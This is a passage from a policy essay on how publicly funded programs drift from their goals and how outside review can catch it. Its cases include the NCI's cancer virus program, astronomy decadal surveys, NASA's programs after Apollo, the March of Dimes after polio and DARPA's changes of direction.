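| 1980 (planned) | 27 |

Contract spending therefore peaked after the critical Zinder report. Tight budgets then began to reduce it. Early in 1978, a new NCI director, Arthur Upton, decided to phase out contracts for basic research. Grants were to rise from 47 percent of the responsible branch's budget in 1978 to 58 percent in 1980. The Cancer Letter's *Obey Surprises Everyone, Including Himself, and Plugs for More Money for NCI* reported that the NCI had dismantled the program by March 1980. The Zinder report clearly changed how officials reviewed contracts, but it was only one of several reasons the program ended.

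The original mission got much less attention. In 1975 John Moloney, who ran the program, expected a cancer vaccine to reach clinical trials within three to four years. Four years later the head of the division said that the work had moved from searching for a virus to studying how cancer develops. Zinder's recommendations had set no deadline for the program to find a human cancer virus or stop looking.

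Moving the money to grants also meant that scientists who worked on less popular viruses might lose their funding. James Duff, who ran the branch, said that grant reviewers tend to favor what their field finds exciting, and that "molecular studies are red hot." The NCI could still give these scientists contracts if an outside board agreed. The harm may have been small, since The Cancer Letter's *DCCP Funds 57 Percent Of Epidemiology R01a In FY 1981* (1981) reported the judgment that the switch had not hurt virus research.

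Another group did ask whether the NCI was looking for the right cause. GAO (1978) reports that in 1975 the same Board's subcommittee on cancer-causing substances in the environment said its subject was underfunded compared with viruses. The subcommittee also thought scientists were unlikely to find human cancers caused by viruses, which later work on liver and cervical cancer showed to be wrong. Zinder's committee had judged the spending on virology appropriate, so each group of experts favored the subject it knew best.

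### How a decadal survey works

In 1964, a committee under Albert Whitford issued astronomy's first decadal survey, a ten-year plan for ground-based telescopes. Other fields, including planetary science, later adopted the method.

NASA and other agencies pay the National Academies to run a survey and tell the Academies roughly what budget to expect. The Academies appoint a steering committee and a set of panels, each responsible for one part of the field. Any scientist can then submit a white paper, a short argument for a question or project. Astronomers submitted more than 860 for the survey published in 2021. The panels use these papers to pick the most important questions and the projects that could answer them.

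The next step is an independent cost estimate. The scientists who propose a telescope usually know too little about what it will cost, and have good reason to hope for a low figure. Since the 2010 astronomy survey, the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that does not build the missions, has estimated the cost of the largest proposals. It compares each design with the actual costs of past missions and adds money for the growth in weight, complexity and schedule that those missions had.

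The steering committee then ranks the projects and writes decision rules for what the agency should do if costs rise or budgets fall. In 2011, for example, planetary scientists most wanted a rover to collect rocks on Mars for a later return to Earth. The independent estimate was $3.5 billion, and the committee told NASA to fly the rover only if it could cut the cost to about $2.5 billion. NASA reused much of an earlier design and spent about $2.4 billion to build and launch the *Perseverance* rover.

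About halfway through the decade, another committee reviews progress. The 2016 committee warned that the top-ranked space mission of the 2010 survey, now called the Roman Space Telescope, was becoming too expensive, and asked for an outside review. The reviewers agreed, and NASA ordered the project to scale back its design to fit a budget of $3.2 billion. NASA might have caught this problem anyway, but the mid-term review gave astronomers outside the project an official chance to object to its cost.

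Particle physicists have a similar process called P5, short for Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel. Physicists first spend a year or more collecting ideas in a study called Snowmass. A panel of about 30 then has to fit a program into budget scenarios that the funding agencies supply, so it must say what it would give up. The agencies don't have to follow the panel's recommendations. In 2023 the panel ranked CMB-S4, a set of telescopes for studying the early universe, first among its new large projects, but the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation withdrew their support in 2025.

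### The James Webb Space Telescope

In their 2001 survey, astronomers ranked the future Webb telescope first among large projects and put its cost at $1 billion. The survey process did not yet include independent cost estimates.

| Date and source of the estimate | Total cost ($ billion) | Expected launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2001: decadal survey | 1.0 | late 2000s |
| 2009: NASA's formal commitment | 5.0 | 2014 |
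| 2010: independent review panel | at least 6.5 | 2015 at the earliest |
| 2011: NASA's new plan | 8.8 | 2018 |
| 2018: NASA, after a second independent review | 9.7 | March 2021 |

Webb launched on December 25, 2021. Even after adjusting for inflation, it cost more than six times the 2001 figure, although the early and late estimates may not cover exactly the same things.

The 2010 panel on the Webb telescope, which NASA set up at a senator's request, blamed budgeting and management rather than the technology. NASA had committed to a budget that left out known costs and held too little in reserve. The panel was right about the causes, but its own cost estimate was still more than $3 billion too low. In 2008, Congress had already required future community surveys to include independent cost estimates, partly because the costs of missions such as Webb had grown so much.

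Webb works superbly, and many astronomers would have chosen it at the full price, but in the survey they ranked it against its rivals as a $1 billion telescope. NASA ended up spending money on it that could have paid for several of those rivals. As with the research promises described earlier, competition favored an optimistic estimate.

### Mars Sample Return

After *Perseverance* landed in 2021, NASA and the European Space Agency planned to bring its samples to Earth. One spacecraft would land on Mars and launch the samples into orbit, and another would catch them and carry them back. In 2020, an independent board had estimated the cost at about $4 billion and judged NASA ready to proceed.

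In 2022 the planetary science survey made completing the mission NASA's highest priority for large missions, at a projected cost of $5.3 billion. Under the survey's decision rule, NASA should ask the White House and Congress for extra money if the cost rose by 20 percent, to about $6.4 billion, or took more than about 35 percent of the planetary science budget in any year. The rule was meant to protect smaller missions, but unlike the 2011 rule for the rover, it included no plan for what to do if the extra money never came.

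A second independent board, chaired by the former NASA official Orlando Figueroa, reported in September 2023 that the program would cost $8 billion to $11 billion and had almost no chance of meeting its planned launch dates of 2027 and 2028. It also found that the budget and schedule had been unrealistic from the beginning and that nobody was clearly in charge. The board still considered the samples worth having and did not recommend cancellation.

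After its own reassessment, NASA warned in April 2024 that the samples might not arrive until 2040. The agency asked companies and its own centers for cheaper plans, and in January 2025 it presented two, at roughly $6 billion to $8 billion, but put off the choice until 2026. The White House then proposed ending the mission. In January 2026, with the samples still on Mars, Congress stopped funding the existing program and provided $110 million for technology that future Mars missions could use.

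The 2023 board did its job by giving NASA and Congress a realistic cost estimate while most of the money was still unspent. Senators had already proposed cancelling the mission if NASA could not stay within $5.3 billion, so the board's report was not the only threat to it. The earlier board and the survey had both worked from figures that were far too low. The accuracy of an independent estimate is limited by the design it describes, and much of this design was still unsettled in 2020.

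### What a community leaves out

Surveys are good for comparing projects within a field and increasingly good for estimating what they cost. They are much worse for checking whether the field serves anyone outside it. This hardly matters in astronomy, where the goal is knowledge and astronomers are the main users of new telescopes. Ranking projects by what astronomers want is close to ranking them by how well they serve the program's goal. But a cancer program is supposed to benefit patients, and its researchers may rank their projects carefully without asking whether any will do so.

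Scheffler describes a 1978 meeting where Upton gathered eminent scientists to assess research on viruses and cancer. Baruch Blumberg, who had discovered the hepatitis B virus, thought that a vaccine against it might prevent liver cancer. David Baltimore, another Nobel laureate, objected that nobody knew how the infection caused cancer. Blumberg answered that vaccines often work before anyone understands the disease. In Scheffler's paraphrase, Baltimore ended the argument by saying that even if the vaccine prevented every case of liver cancer in East Africa, it would not meet the NCI's mandate to deal with cancer in the United States. That was a defensible reading of an American law, but the scientists' expertise could not settle whose cancers should count.

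A community can also appear to agree more than it does. Scientists know that Congress is more likely to fund a field that seems united, so those whose projects aren't chosen have a reason to keep quiet. This apparent agreement gives surveys much of their political influence, but it can hide the objections that an outside reviewer most needs to hear.

Some fields do take their mission seriously when asked to in a community survey. In 2020, after a long consultation, American fusion scientists called for more work on the materials and technology that a pilot power plant would need. Private companies and Congress were by then interested in building one, which probably helped.

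### Who should review a program, and what should follow

The managers of a program should not choose its reviewers. A body above the program should choose them, and it should be in a position to accept a finding that the program has failed, as the Board was with the virus program. AI companies have begun to let in outside evaluators, and they face the same question of who should choose them.

Reviewers should disclose their interests before they are appointed. GAO found that the NCI was appointing advisers first and examining their finances afterward, and an official doubted that much could be done if a conflict emerged later. Ten of 57 advisers were leading contracts from the division concerned, worth about $19.5 million over less than five years. GAO looked at the contracts of four of the ten and saw no sign that their committee seats had influenced the awards. A financial stake doesn't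 prove bias, but checking for one in advance takes little effort.

Excluding everyone with a stake in the work would often rule out nearly everyone who understands it. A funder could instead ask two groups different questions. Specialists would judge whether the research is sound and the cost realistic. People from neighboring fields and those the program is meant to serve, such as patients, would judge whether the research is the best way to achieve the mission. For the virus program in 1973, the second group might have included epidemiologists and vaccine makers. They could have said how much of its money the NCI should spend on virus research, and what result by 1978 would justify continuing the search.

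Reviewers also need time. Baker, in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*, argues that full-time staff may understand cancer research as a whole better than a committee that meets for three days three times a year. Baker directed the NCI when Wade's critics were complaining about it, so the argument is partly self-defense, but nine days a year is too little time to audit 131 contracts. Zinder's committee took about a year to review one program. Later committees would need their own staff, the rejected proposals as well as the successful ones, the managers' internal cost estimates, and interviews with people who depend on the program for money. Those interviews would need to be private, since Wade's sources are unlikely to have spoken so freely in front of the officials who renewed their contracts.

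A bad report should start a process that the program's managers cannot stop. American law required the head of an agency to tell Congress within 60 days what the agency had done about GAO's recommendations, but it did not require the agency to adopt them. The Board went further when it appointed Amos's group to check on the NCI. A funder could go further still by holding back part of the next year's budget until the follow-up group either confirms that the program has made the changes or accepts its reasons for refusing.

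The original ranking of a large project should state what happens if its cost grows. For example, a 20 percent increase could lead the agency to order a new independent estimate, and at 50 percent the project would have to compete for its place again. Webb would have passed the 50 percent threshold years before NASA committed to it in 2009. It might well have kept its place, but astronomers would have known which other missions they were giving up. Congress limited Webb's development cost to $8 billion in 2011, but raised the limit when the project exceeded it in 2018. By then the telescope was nearly finished, and abandoning it would have saved little.

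## Deciding what follows when the goal is reached: NASA after Apollo

Most safeguards against drift are for programs that might fail. In July 1969 NASA reached the goal President Kennedy had set eight years earlier. It still had its launch pads, research centers and a workforce of about 190,000, but no agreed next goal. People have argued ever since about whether the United States sends astronauts into space for a purpose or to keep NASA busy.

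### What Apollo left behind

In May 1961 Kennedy committed the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out. The mission statement was unusually clear, with a deadline and a result anyone could check on television, but it did not cover what should happen afterward.

NASA grew quickly to meet the deadline. According to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, its own staff rose from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 by 1966, and contractor employees rose from 36,500 to 376,700 in five years. Lafleur's *Costs of US piloted programs* puts the cost of Apollo at about $20 billion at the time, or $109 billion in 2010 dollars.

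NASA's decline began before the Moon landing. According to NASA's *55 Years Ago*, the agency's budget peaked in 1966, and its administrator shut down production of the Saturn V Moon rocket in 1968. Apart from the remaining Moon flights and a small space station called Skylab, NASA had no approved plans for astronauts after about 1975. Its leaders had concentrated on meeting Kennedy's deadline and paid less attention to what would follow.

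NASA's budget fell from a peak of almost $6 billion to $3.7 billion by 1970. Gawdiak and Fedor (1994), in *NASA Historical Data Book*, report that the agency cut its own staff by about a third between 1969 and 1978. But it kept nearly all the facilities that a large program had needed. It had ten field centers in 1968, closed one in 1970, and returned to ten in 1974 by making a Mississippi test site a separate center. Its land shrank from about 142,000 acres to 136,000.

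### The plans of 1969

President Nixon asked a Space Task Group to recommend what should come next. Vice President Spiro Agnew chaired it, and NASA's own head, Thomas Paine, was a member. Space Task Group's *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969) proposed a landing on Mars before the end of the century as the long-range goal and offered three options:

| Option | Mars landing | NASA's annual spending |
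|---|---|---|
| I | Mid-1980s | $8–10 billion by 1980 |
| II | Launch in 1986 | $5.7 billion in 1976, nearly $8 billion in the early 1980s |
| III | No date | $5.7 billion in 1976 |

All three included a space station and a reusable shuttle to supply it. The Space Task Group also estimated that a program of robotic science, with no astronauts after Skylab, would cost $2–3 billion a year, but it treated that program as a lower limit and advised against it. One of its arguments was that the skilled workforce and facilities built up for Apollo needed "a new focus" if the country wanted to keep them. This argument supports looking for a goal, but it does not favor Mars over any other goal that would employ the same people.

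Nixon turned down all three options. By 1974 NASA's budget was just over $3 billion, or about $2.3 billion in 1969 dollars when adjusted for consumer prices. The Task Group had said that a budget of that size could not support any human spaceflight. NASA kept its human spaceflight program anyway, and much of what went wrong later resulted from the mismatch between the program and its budget.

### Promises for the Shuttle

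The Shuttle was the only large piece of the 1969 plans to survive. It was meant to carry crews to space stations, and without stations NASA needed another use for it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after the second fatal Shuttle accident, describes how NASA found one. NASA argued that a reusable vehicle would save money if it launched every American satellite, including the military's. This required about 50 flights a year. The military wanted a large cargo bay and the ability to land far to the side of the orbital path, so the Shuttle needed big wings and stronger heat protection. The White House budget office then capped the development cost, so NASA chose boosters that were cheaper to develop but more expensive to operate.

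| | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Development | $5.15 billion | About 15 percent over projection |
| Flights a year | About 50 | 9 at most, between 4 and 5 on average |
| Preparation between flights | 10 working days | 67 days on average by the end of 1985 |
| Flights per vehicle | 100 | 39 at most |
| Cost per flight, in 2010 dollars | About $33 million | About $1.2 billion (1982–2010) |

The promised cost per Shuttle flight was $7.7 million in 1972, converted here with the price index in *Space Shuttle Costs* (Pielke, 2011). The actual cost, also from Pielke, was about $1.5 billion per flight including development. The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two accidents killed 14 astronauts.

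Most of the Shuttle's cost did not depend on how often it flew. In 1997 NASA spent $4.1 billion on eight flights, and in 2004 it spent $5.0 billion on none (both in 2010 dollars). Spending averaged about $5.3 billion a year from 1982 to 2010. If that money had somehow paid for 50 flights a year, each would have cost about $106 million, still three times the promised cost. So the low flight rate accounts for most of the gap, but the original estimate was too low even for 50 flights a year.

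White House budget officials knew in 1972 that the studies of the space shuttle were too optimistic. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, Nixon approved the program for reasons other than the savings. It would create jobs in important states in an election year, and NASA's new administrator, James Fletcher, had told the White House that it was "unthinkable" for other countries to have people in space while the United States did not.

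### A station for the Shuttle to visit

President Reagan declared the Shuttle fully operational in July 1982, after only four flights. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, this was partly because NASA wanted quick approval for a space station, which could not go forward while the Shuttle still counted as experimental. Eighteen months later Reagan told NASA to build a permanently occupied station within a decade, and the agency said it could do so for about $8 billion.

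GAO's *Space Station* found that by 1991 the estimate had risen to $12.3 billion in 1984 dollars, for a somewhat less capable station. Ground facilities, staff, Shuttle flights and operations brought the total to $38.3 billion in nominal dollars. NASA had spent $11.2 billion on the project before a redesign brought in Russia. The first piece reached orbit in 1998.

SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG* puts the station's cost to the United States by 2013 at about $75 billion, including $30.7 billion for 37 Shuttle launches. At roughly $3 billion a year since then, the total is now well above $100 billion. The first price of $8 billion left out launches, operations and decades of inflation, so comparing it with the total is unfair. But Congress had to approve the project on that price, which excluded most of what the country would eventually pay.

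The station has supported a lot of research, especially on how the human body copes with long flights. Still, Boulder Weekly's *Report provides roadmap for human spaceflight* describes it as a destination "still searching to explain its purpose." The station did give the Shuttle somewhere to go, and the Shuttle had originally needed stations to justify it.

### Back to the Moon, several times

Presidents and commissions kept proposing destinations farther away.

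| Year | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | A commission proposed settlements from the Moon to Mars | No program followed |
| 1989 | George H. W. Bush proposed a return to the Moon, then Mars | Congress did not fund it |
| 2004 | George W. Bush set a Moon landing by 2020 (the Constellation program) | Barack Obama canceled it in 2010 |
| 2010 | Obama set a visit to an asteroid by 2025 | Donald Trump returned to the Moon in 2017 |
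| 2019 | The Trump administration set a Moon landing by 2024 (now the Artemis program) | NASA now aims for 2028 |

NASA kept some of its hardware when its destinations changed. It began the Orion capsule for Constellation, kept it for the asteroid plan, and now uses it for Artemis. In 2010, Congress ordered the Space Launch System, the rocket that critics nicknamed the Senate Launch System. Congress also told NASA to reuse existing contracts, workers and Shuttle parts where practicable.

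Artemis I sent an empty Orion around the Moon in November 2022, and Artemis II took astronauts on a lunar flyby in 2026. Artemis III was to be the first landing, but in February 2026 NASA changed it to a rehearsal in Earth orbit, in which Orion will dock with commercial landers. *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028* (Sauers, 2026) reports that the mission was three months behind schedule by September and would launch in summer 2027 at best. NASA will choose between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin for the 2028 landing once tests show which is better, according to *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (CBS News, 2026).

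The February changes also set aside Gateway, a planned station in lunar orbit, in favor of a base on the surface. NASA's inspector general found that contracts for the canceled Artemis hardware had reached $5.9 billion (Dinner, 2026, *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds*). The agency also removed $1.6 billion of work on a halted launch tower from its assets (Jspace News, 2026, *NASA's fiscal 2026 net cost rose 4% to $24.7 billion*). In 2022 the inspector general had estimated that each of the first four Artemis launches would cost $4.1 billion, excluding development and the landers.

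Some of these changes look sensible. An extra test flight makes the landing safer, and stopping work on a tower that NASA no longer needs is better than finishing it. The cancellations were so expensive because NASA had started building equipment for later missions long before anyone had decided what those missions would be.

### What official inquiries said about purpose

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had gone three decades without a national mandate for a compelling mission that required people in space. NASA therefore had to win over many different groups to get its money, usually got less than it needed, and tried "to do too much with too little." The Board listed the lack of an agreed national vision among the organizational causes of the accident. It also observed that the absence of an ambitious goal was a policy choice, since leaders had declined many chances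 to adopt one.

In 2009 a committee under the aerospace executive Norman Augustine reviewed Constellation. SpaceRef's *Augustine Committee Report* (2009) reproduces the committee's conclusion that human spaceflight was on "an unsustainable trajectory" because its goals did not match its resources. The committee's *Summary Report of the Review of US Human Space Flight Plans Committee* advised planners to choose goals first and let destinations follow from them. It also advised that the country accept lesser goals if it could not afford the ones it wanted.

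The committee's own choice of goal, the expansion of civilization into the solar system, is less helpful. According to testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, science, economic growth, education and international ties were each important, but only this goal could justify the cost and risk of sending people. No one could tell within a century whether a program was succeeding at it, and almost any flight could count as a step toward it.

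The National Research Council's 2014 report *Pathways to Exploration* reached a similar view. It found that no single practical benefit justified human spaceflight, though practical and aspirational reasons together might. It named Mars as the distant goal, recommended committing to a fixed sequence of steps toward it, and warned that a budget rising only with inflation would never get people there. Artemis now aims for a long-term presence on the Moon, but NASA would still have trouble saying what result would show that the presence was worth its cost.

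### Hardware first or a deliberate choice

On one reading of this history, the hardware and jobs came first and NASA found goals for them afterward. The Shuttle's purpose changed from serving stations to launching satellites, but it remained the next project. Orion has had three destinations. Congress specified the parts and contractors for a rocket before the country had a lasting plan for using it. The 1969 argument that a workforce needed a new focus closely fits the definition of goal displacement.

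The other reading is that Apollo was one project of an agency with a wider mission. The 1958 law that created NASA gave it broad purposes. In the 1970s, on a reduced budget, it sent probes to Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, and launched satellites to monitor crops and pollution. A democracy can also legitimately choose to pay for a national presence in space. Congress funded it every year, often after fierce argument. In June 1993 the House came within one vote of canceling the space station, so its members almost certainly knew they had a choice.

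The second reading is right that this was not quiet drift, since presidents announced the big decisions and legislators voted on them. It is less convincing on whether they knew what they were choosing, because someone who votes for a Shuttle expected to cost $33 million a flight has not agreed to one that costs $1.2 billion. The reasons offered in public were also often not the ones that decided the matter, so outsiders were checking the wrong claims.

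If Nixon had announced that the goal was to keep Americans in space, NASA could have asked for the cheapest way to do it. It already had the Apollo capsule, which carried three crews to Skylab in 1973. A small capsule might have met that goal at much lower cost than the Space Shuttle, which was designed to carry every satellite in the country. It would also have employed fewer people, which may be why nobody in power stated the goal that way.

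NASA's robotic science program is a useful contrast to its human spaceflight program. In community surveys, scientists start from research questions and then choose missions to answer them, although the surveys have had trouble with costs. In human spaceflight, NASA has mostly started with vehicles, and a succession of committees has tried to decide what questions they should be used to answer.

### Buying rides instead of building rockets

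NASA found a partial remedy. From 2006 it paid companies to develop their own spacecraft for supplying the station, with a fixed payment for each milestone. SpaceX received $396 million and Orbital Sciences $288 million. A third company, Rocketplane Kistler, failed to raise private money on time, and NASA ended its agreement in 2007 after paying about $32 million. NASA later estimated that developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket by its own methods would have cost between $1.7 billion and $4 billion, compared with the roughly $300 million SpaceX spent.

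In 2014 NASA awarded fixed-price contracts for flying astronauts, worth up to $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. In 2019 the inspector general estimated that a seat would cost $90 million on Boeing's capsule and $55 million on SpaceX's. A four-person SpaceX flight would therefore cost about $220 million, far less than a Shuttle flight, although the Shuttle carried seven people and a large cargo.

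SpaceX first flew astronauts in 2020. Boeing's first crew went up in 2024, but the capsule had thruster trouble and came back empty. NASA OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026) still describes the two companies as working to certify and operate their spacecraft. Fixed prices left Boeing to absorb about $2 billion in losses, though they did not prevent its delays. NASA could keep flying because it had two suppliers.

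These contracts make it easier for NASA to drop a vehicle that does not work, because it has bought a delivery and has no factory of its own to keep open. However, they don't help NASA choose its goals. Even with cheaper rides to the station, it still has to decide what the crews should do there. Contractors can also lobby for a destination, just as field centers can, and a company selling a Moon lander has an obvious interest in NASA choosing the Moon.

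### Disband, shrink or adopt a new goal

Disbanding is the best protection against goal displacement, and it suits a program with one deliverable and people who can easily find other work. The Human Genome Project could end when it had its sequence. But some skills take years to rebuild. The United States could not launch its own astronauts from 1975 to 1981 or from 2011 to 2020, and it recovered both times, but NASA had kept its astronauts and engineers. Closing NASA in 1970 would also have ended its weather satellites, planetary probes and aircraft research, which had their own purposes. A funder can instead close only the finished program.

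Shrinking was the cheapest option in 1969. The Task Group's plan without astronauts would have expanded robotic science and matched the budget NASA actually got. But it would have given up national presence, which many voters valued, and forced NASA to close centers in the districts of powerful legislators.

It would also have been hard on workers, though more planning could have helped. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport* reports that Kurt Debus, who ran the Kennedy Space Center, hoped that normal departures would absorb much of a 20 percent cut. Between 14 and 25 percent of contractor workers there left each year. At those rates, with no hiring or layoffs, a workforce halves in roughly two and a half to four and a half years. The Apollo launch workforce instead halved in two. If NASA had started planning when its budget peaked in 1966, it would have had time to make most of the cuts gradually.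 It would still have had to pay some people to stay, since the best ones tend to leave first and the last crews needed safe launches too.

An organization that reaches its goal can keep its experienced team together by adopting a new one, as the March of Dimes did. The danger is that the team will choose a goal that suits itself. The simplest check is to ask whether anyone would create this organization today to pursue the proposed goal. In 1969, a fair review would have put that question to people outside NASA and given Nixon the plan without astronauts as a full option with its own advocates.

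The new goal should then be as easy to check as Kennedy's was. For the Shuttle, Nixon could have announced something like this:

> By the end of 1985, the Shuttle will launch satellites for half the cost of the same launches on existing rockets. GAO will calculate the cost, including a share of development costs. If the Shuttle misses the target, the government will move its satellites back to ordinary rockets, and Congress will vote separately on whether to pay for astronauts.

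The Shuttle would have missed by a wide margin. The United States moved most satellites to other rockets anyway, but only after the *Challenger* accident killed seven people in January 1986.

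## Telling drift from a justified change of direction

An open decision, like those about NASA's future after Apollo, can still rest on bad reasons, and a program can make a sensible change without telling anybody. Anyone judging a change therefore has to ask more than whether it was made openly, and should look for the answers in documents written before its outcome was known.

### Five questions

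1. Did the people in charge announce the change and say what the program would stop doing?
2. Did the change answer new evidence, such as a discovery, a failed experiment or a smaller budget?
3. Did someone outside the program, with the power to refuse, accept the reasons?
4. Can someone trace a route from the current work to the mission, or to a new mission that the program has announced?
5. Did the people who stood to gain from the change also decide it?

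The fourth question, about the route, matters most. A route is a series of steps, each of which could fail in a way that people would notice, so "better understanding will help in the end" does not qualify. If nobody can describe a route, the program has drifted, even if it changed direction openly.

If the answer to the fifth question is yes, the judge should want stronger answers to the second and third. A yes doesn't prove drift, because the people who know a subject best usually gain when it gets more money.

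The philosopher Imre Lakatos faced a similar problem with scientific theories. Scientists seldom abandon a theory because one observation contradicts it, and they are often right not to. Lakatos used "research programme" to mean a series of related theories, not a funded body of work. Its supporters protect a core of claims by adjusting other assumptions. He called a programme progressive if the adjustments led to new predictions, some of which came true, and degenerating if they only explained failures after the event. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where to look, and found Neptune in 1846. They also proposed an unseen planet to explain deviations in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it.

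The same standard applies to a program that has missed a target. Its revised plan should include a new forecast of what the program will achieve by a stated date, and a plan that only explains the last failure should count against the program.

Lakatos admitted that a degenerating programme can recover, so he could not say when its supporters should give up. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that no one can use a standard with no time limit to decide what to do. This objection is serious for scientists but less so for funders. A funder only has to decide that the money would do more good elsewhere, which doesn't require deciding that the idea is dead.

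### The March of Dimes after polio

The March of Dimes appears in the literature on goal succession largely because the sociologist David Sills studied it in *The Volunteers* (1957), when it was called the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. The book came out a year before the foundation announced its next goal, so it could not cover how the change went.

The foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, foresaw the problem in 1951, when Jonas Salk had only begun work on a vaccine. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) describes the planning that followed. Gallup polled 2,000 people, and Columbia University researchers interviewed 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public. Melvin Glasser, whom O'Connor had hired to think about the future, wrote 28 criteria for a new program and found 16 neglected health problems. Outside experts reviewed the detailed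 proposals. In July 1958, three years after a national trial had shown that the vaccine worked, O'Connor announced that the foundation would take on birth defects, arthritis and other diseases as well as polio.

The foundation does very well on the first two questions and badly on the fifth. O'Connor and his staff were deciding whether their own organization should continue, and O'Connor said that closing it would be "a criminal disservice to the American people." Glasser's criteria were for judging new programs, so they could not show whether closing would have been better. One essential criterion was that the problem threaten people everywhere, which suited a charity that depended on small gifts. *Defining preventable birth defects* (Dron, 2025) quotes Glasser telling O'Connor that donors gave out of "fantasy hope" and that a program needed the promise of a solution "regardless of how far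 in the future." Mary Lasker recalled in an oral history at Columbia University that O'Connor said in 1955 that mental health was the country's greatest problem. The foundation's leaders passed over mental illness partly because its research had little to offer there, and partly because they expected the shame around it to deter donors.

The new mission was also too vague to check. O'Connor called the foundation a "flexible force" that could take on any disease, and prepared for reporters to ask whether this was "a blank check." Donations fell for ten years from a peak of more than $64 million in 1954. By 1959 chapters in half the states owed about $7 million in hospital bills for polio patients that they could not pay. O'Connor had promised to keep paying for these patients' care but stopped in 1960. A group of the patients had written in Toomey Gazette's *An Editorial* (1959) that the March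 of Dimes had helped nearly every one of them financially "in a staggering way."

In 1964 the foundation handed arthritis to another charity, and in 1965, when it concentrated on birth defects, donations rose for the first time in a decade. The narrower mission led to results that people could check. According to its own history, the March of Dimes ran a 1998 campaign to get women to take folic acid, which helped reduce defects of the brain and spine once the government had also required manufacturers to add the vitamin to grain. The charity did worse with its 2003 goal of cutting the rate of premature births by at least 15 percent by 2010. The rate kept rising at first, and in 2008 the charity extended the campaign to 2020. By Lakatos's standard, a later deadline also needs a new forecast and a reason to believe it.

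The change in 1958 was still goal succession rather than quiet drift, but the mission the foundation settled on in 1965 is much easier to defend than the one it first announced.

### DARPA's changes of direction

DARPA changed direction repeatedly while its mission, protecting the United States from technological surprise, stayed roughly the same. In the 1960s its computing office funded the most promising research it could find, on the theory that what was good for the country would be good for the military. *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA* (Gilliam, 2025) reports that Larry Roberts built the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, mainly with general uses in mind. The theory worked very well for computing, but it could have justified almost any research.

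During the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required military research to have a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function," in the wording Azoulay and colleagues quote. Congress repealed it within the year, but DARPA's managers knew they were being watched. Roberts recalled that they rewrote their submissions on artificial intelligence to stress its possible impact instead of the theory. They also added more development work, but Roberts kept his basic research budget. Anyone who read only the submissions would have thought the research had changed more than it had, so anyone judging whether a program has drifted has to trace its changes of direction from the work itself.

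As DARPA's director in the mid-1970s, Heilmeier mocked the agency as "NSF West," after the National Science Foundation, and pushed its managers to produce applications. His successor, Robert Fossum, partly reversed this. Robert Kahn agreed to run the computing office only if DARPA spent more on basic computing research, and by 1982 the office had $82 million a year. Kahn had set the terms of a change that enlarged his own office, which counts against the change on the fifth question. In the change's favor, DARPA's director made the decision and told Congress that the agency's funding had fallen steadily from 1970 to 1976, after inflation.

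Tony Tether moved DARPA back toward military uses after 2001. He often required a "budget wedge," a formal promise from one of the armed services to keep funding a project if the research met its targets. This is about the strongest outside approval a program can get, because the outsider commits its own money. But this requirement would probably have ruled out the self-driving vehicle that DARPA funded in the 1980s, which the Army didn't particularly want. Although the project's main contractor did badly, the work survived at Carnegie Mellon University, which became a center for research on autonomous vehicles.

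Under Tether, the share of DARPA's money that went to academic researchers fell by half. Azoulay and colleagues write that the agency's total funding stayed level, while *Darpa Takes $300 Million Hit*, a news report on Military.com, reports that it rose after September 2001. If the total did rise, universities lost less money than the change in their share suggests. According to the news report, Tether's regular project reviews also unexpectedly slowed spending, so much that the Pentagon cut the next year's budget by about 10 percent.

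This was not mission drift, though university scientists could reasonably call it a loss. DARPA's mission was military, the country was at war, and the change was public. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether DARPA still funded enough early research to prevent surprises twenty years later. Gilliam argues that no period was simply better for ambitious work, and cites a program under Tether that made major advances in artificial arms linked to the nervous system. One program is weak evidence for that claim, but it does show that strict rules left some room for ambition.

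Most of these changes were responses to a war, a new director or an angry Congress rather than to a discovery about what kind of research works. Elected officials are entitled to change a military agency's priorities for such reasons, but we can learn little from these changes about whether open-ended or directed research served DARPA better.

### What came out of tumor virology

The NCI's virus program, which the Zinder report accused of existing for its own sake, never produced the cancer vaccine it was looking for. Baker argues that it succeeded anyway, and quotes James Watson, who complained in 1982 of an "unfair public misconception" that it had failed. Baker also quotes Anthony Fauci, who said that scientists' knowledge of AIDS came largely from earlier work on viruses, genes and cancer.

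Research on animal tumor viruses did produce real benefits. In 1970 it led to the discovery of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and in 1983 a team in Paris detected HIV by testing for that enzyme. Varmus and Bishop's discovery of oncogenes in normal cells started from a gene in a chicken tumor virus. The cancer drug imatinib, approved in 2001, blocks the product of a gene first identified in a mouse leukemia virus. It is harder to say how much of this depended on the NCI's program, because ordinary grants also paid for research on tumor viruses.

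Some of the benefits were planned. In 1959, experts convened by the NCI proposed standardizing cell cultures and setting up a central tissue bank, and the program deserves full credit for the materials of this kind that other laboratories used. Baker also gives the original aim as finding out whether viruses caused any human tumors and, if so, whether vaccines could prevent them. A program with that aim could have succeeded by finding that the answer was no, if someone had set a deadline for answering.

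Nobody planned for oncogenes or AIDS, so these discoveries do not show that the officials of 1964 chose well given what they knew. Any big virology program, including one that relied on grants, would probably have turned up something useful. Suppose that half of all programs have drifted, and that 60 percent of the sound programs and 50 percent of the drifting ones produce valuable by-products. Learning that a program produced one then lowers the chance that it drifted only from 50 percent to about 45 percent.

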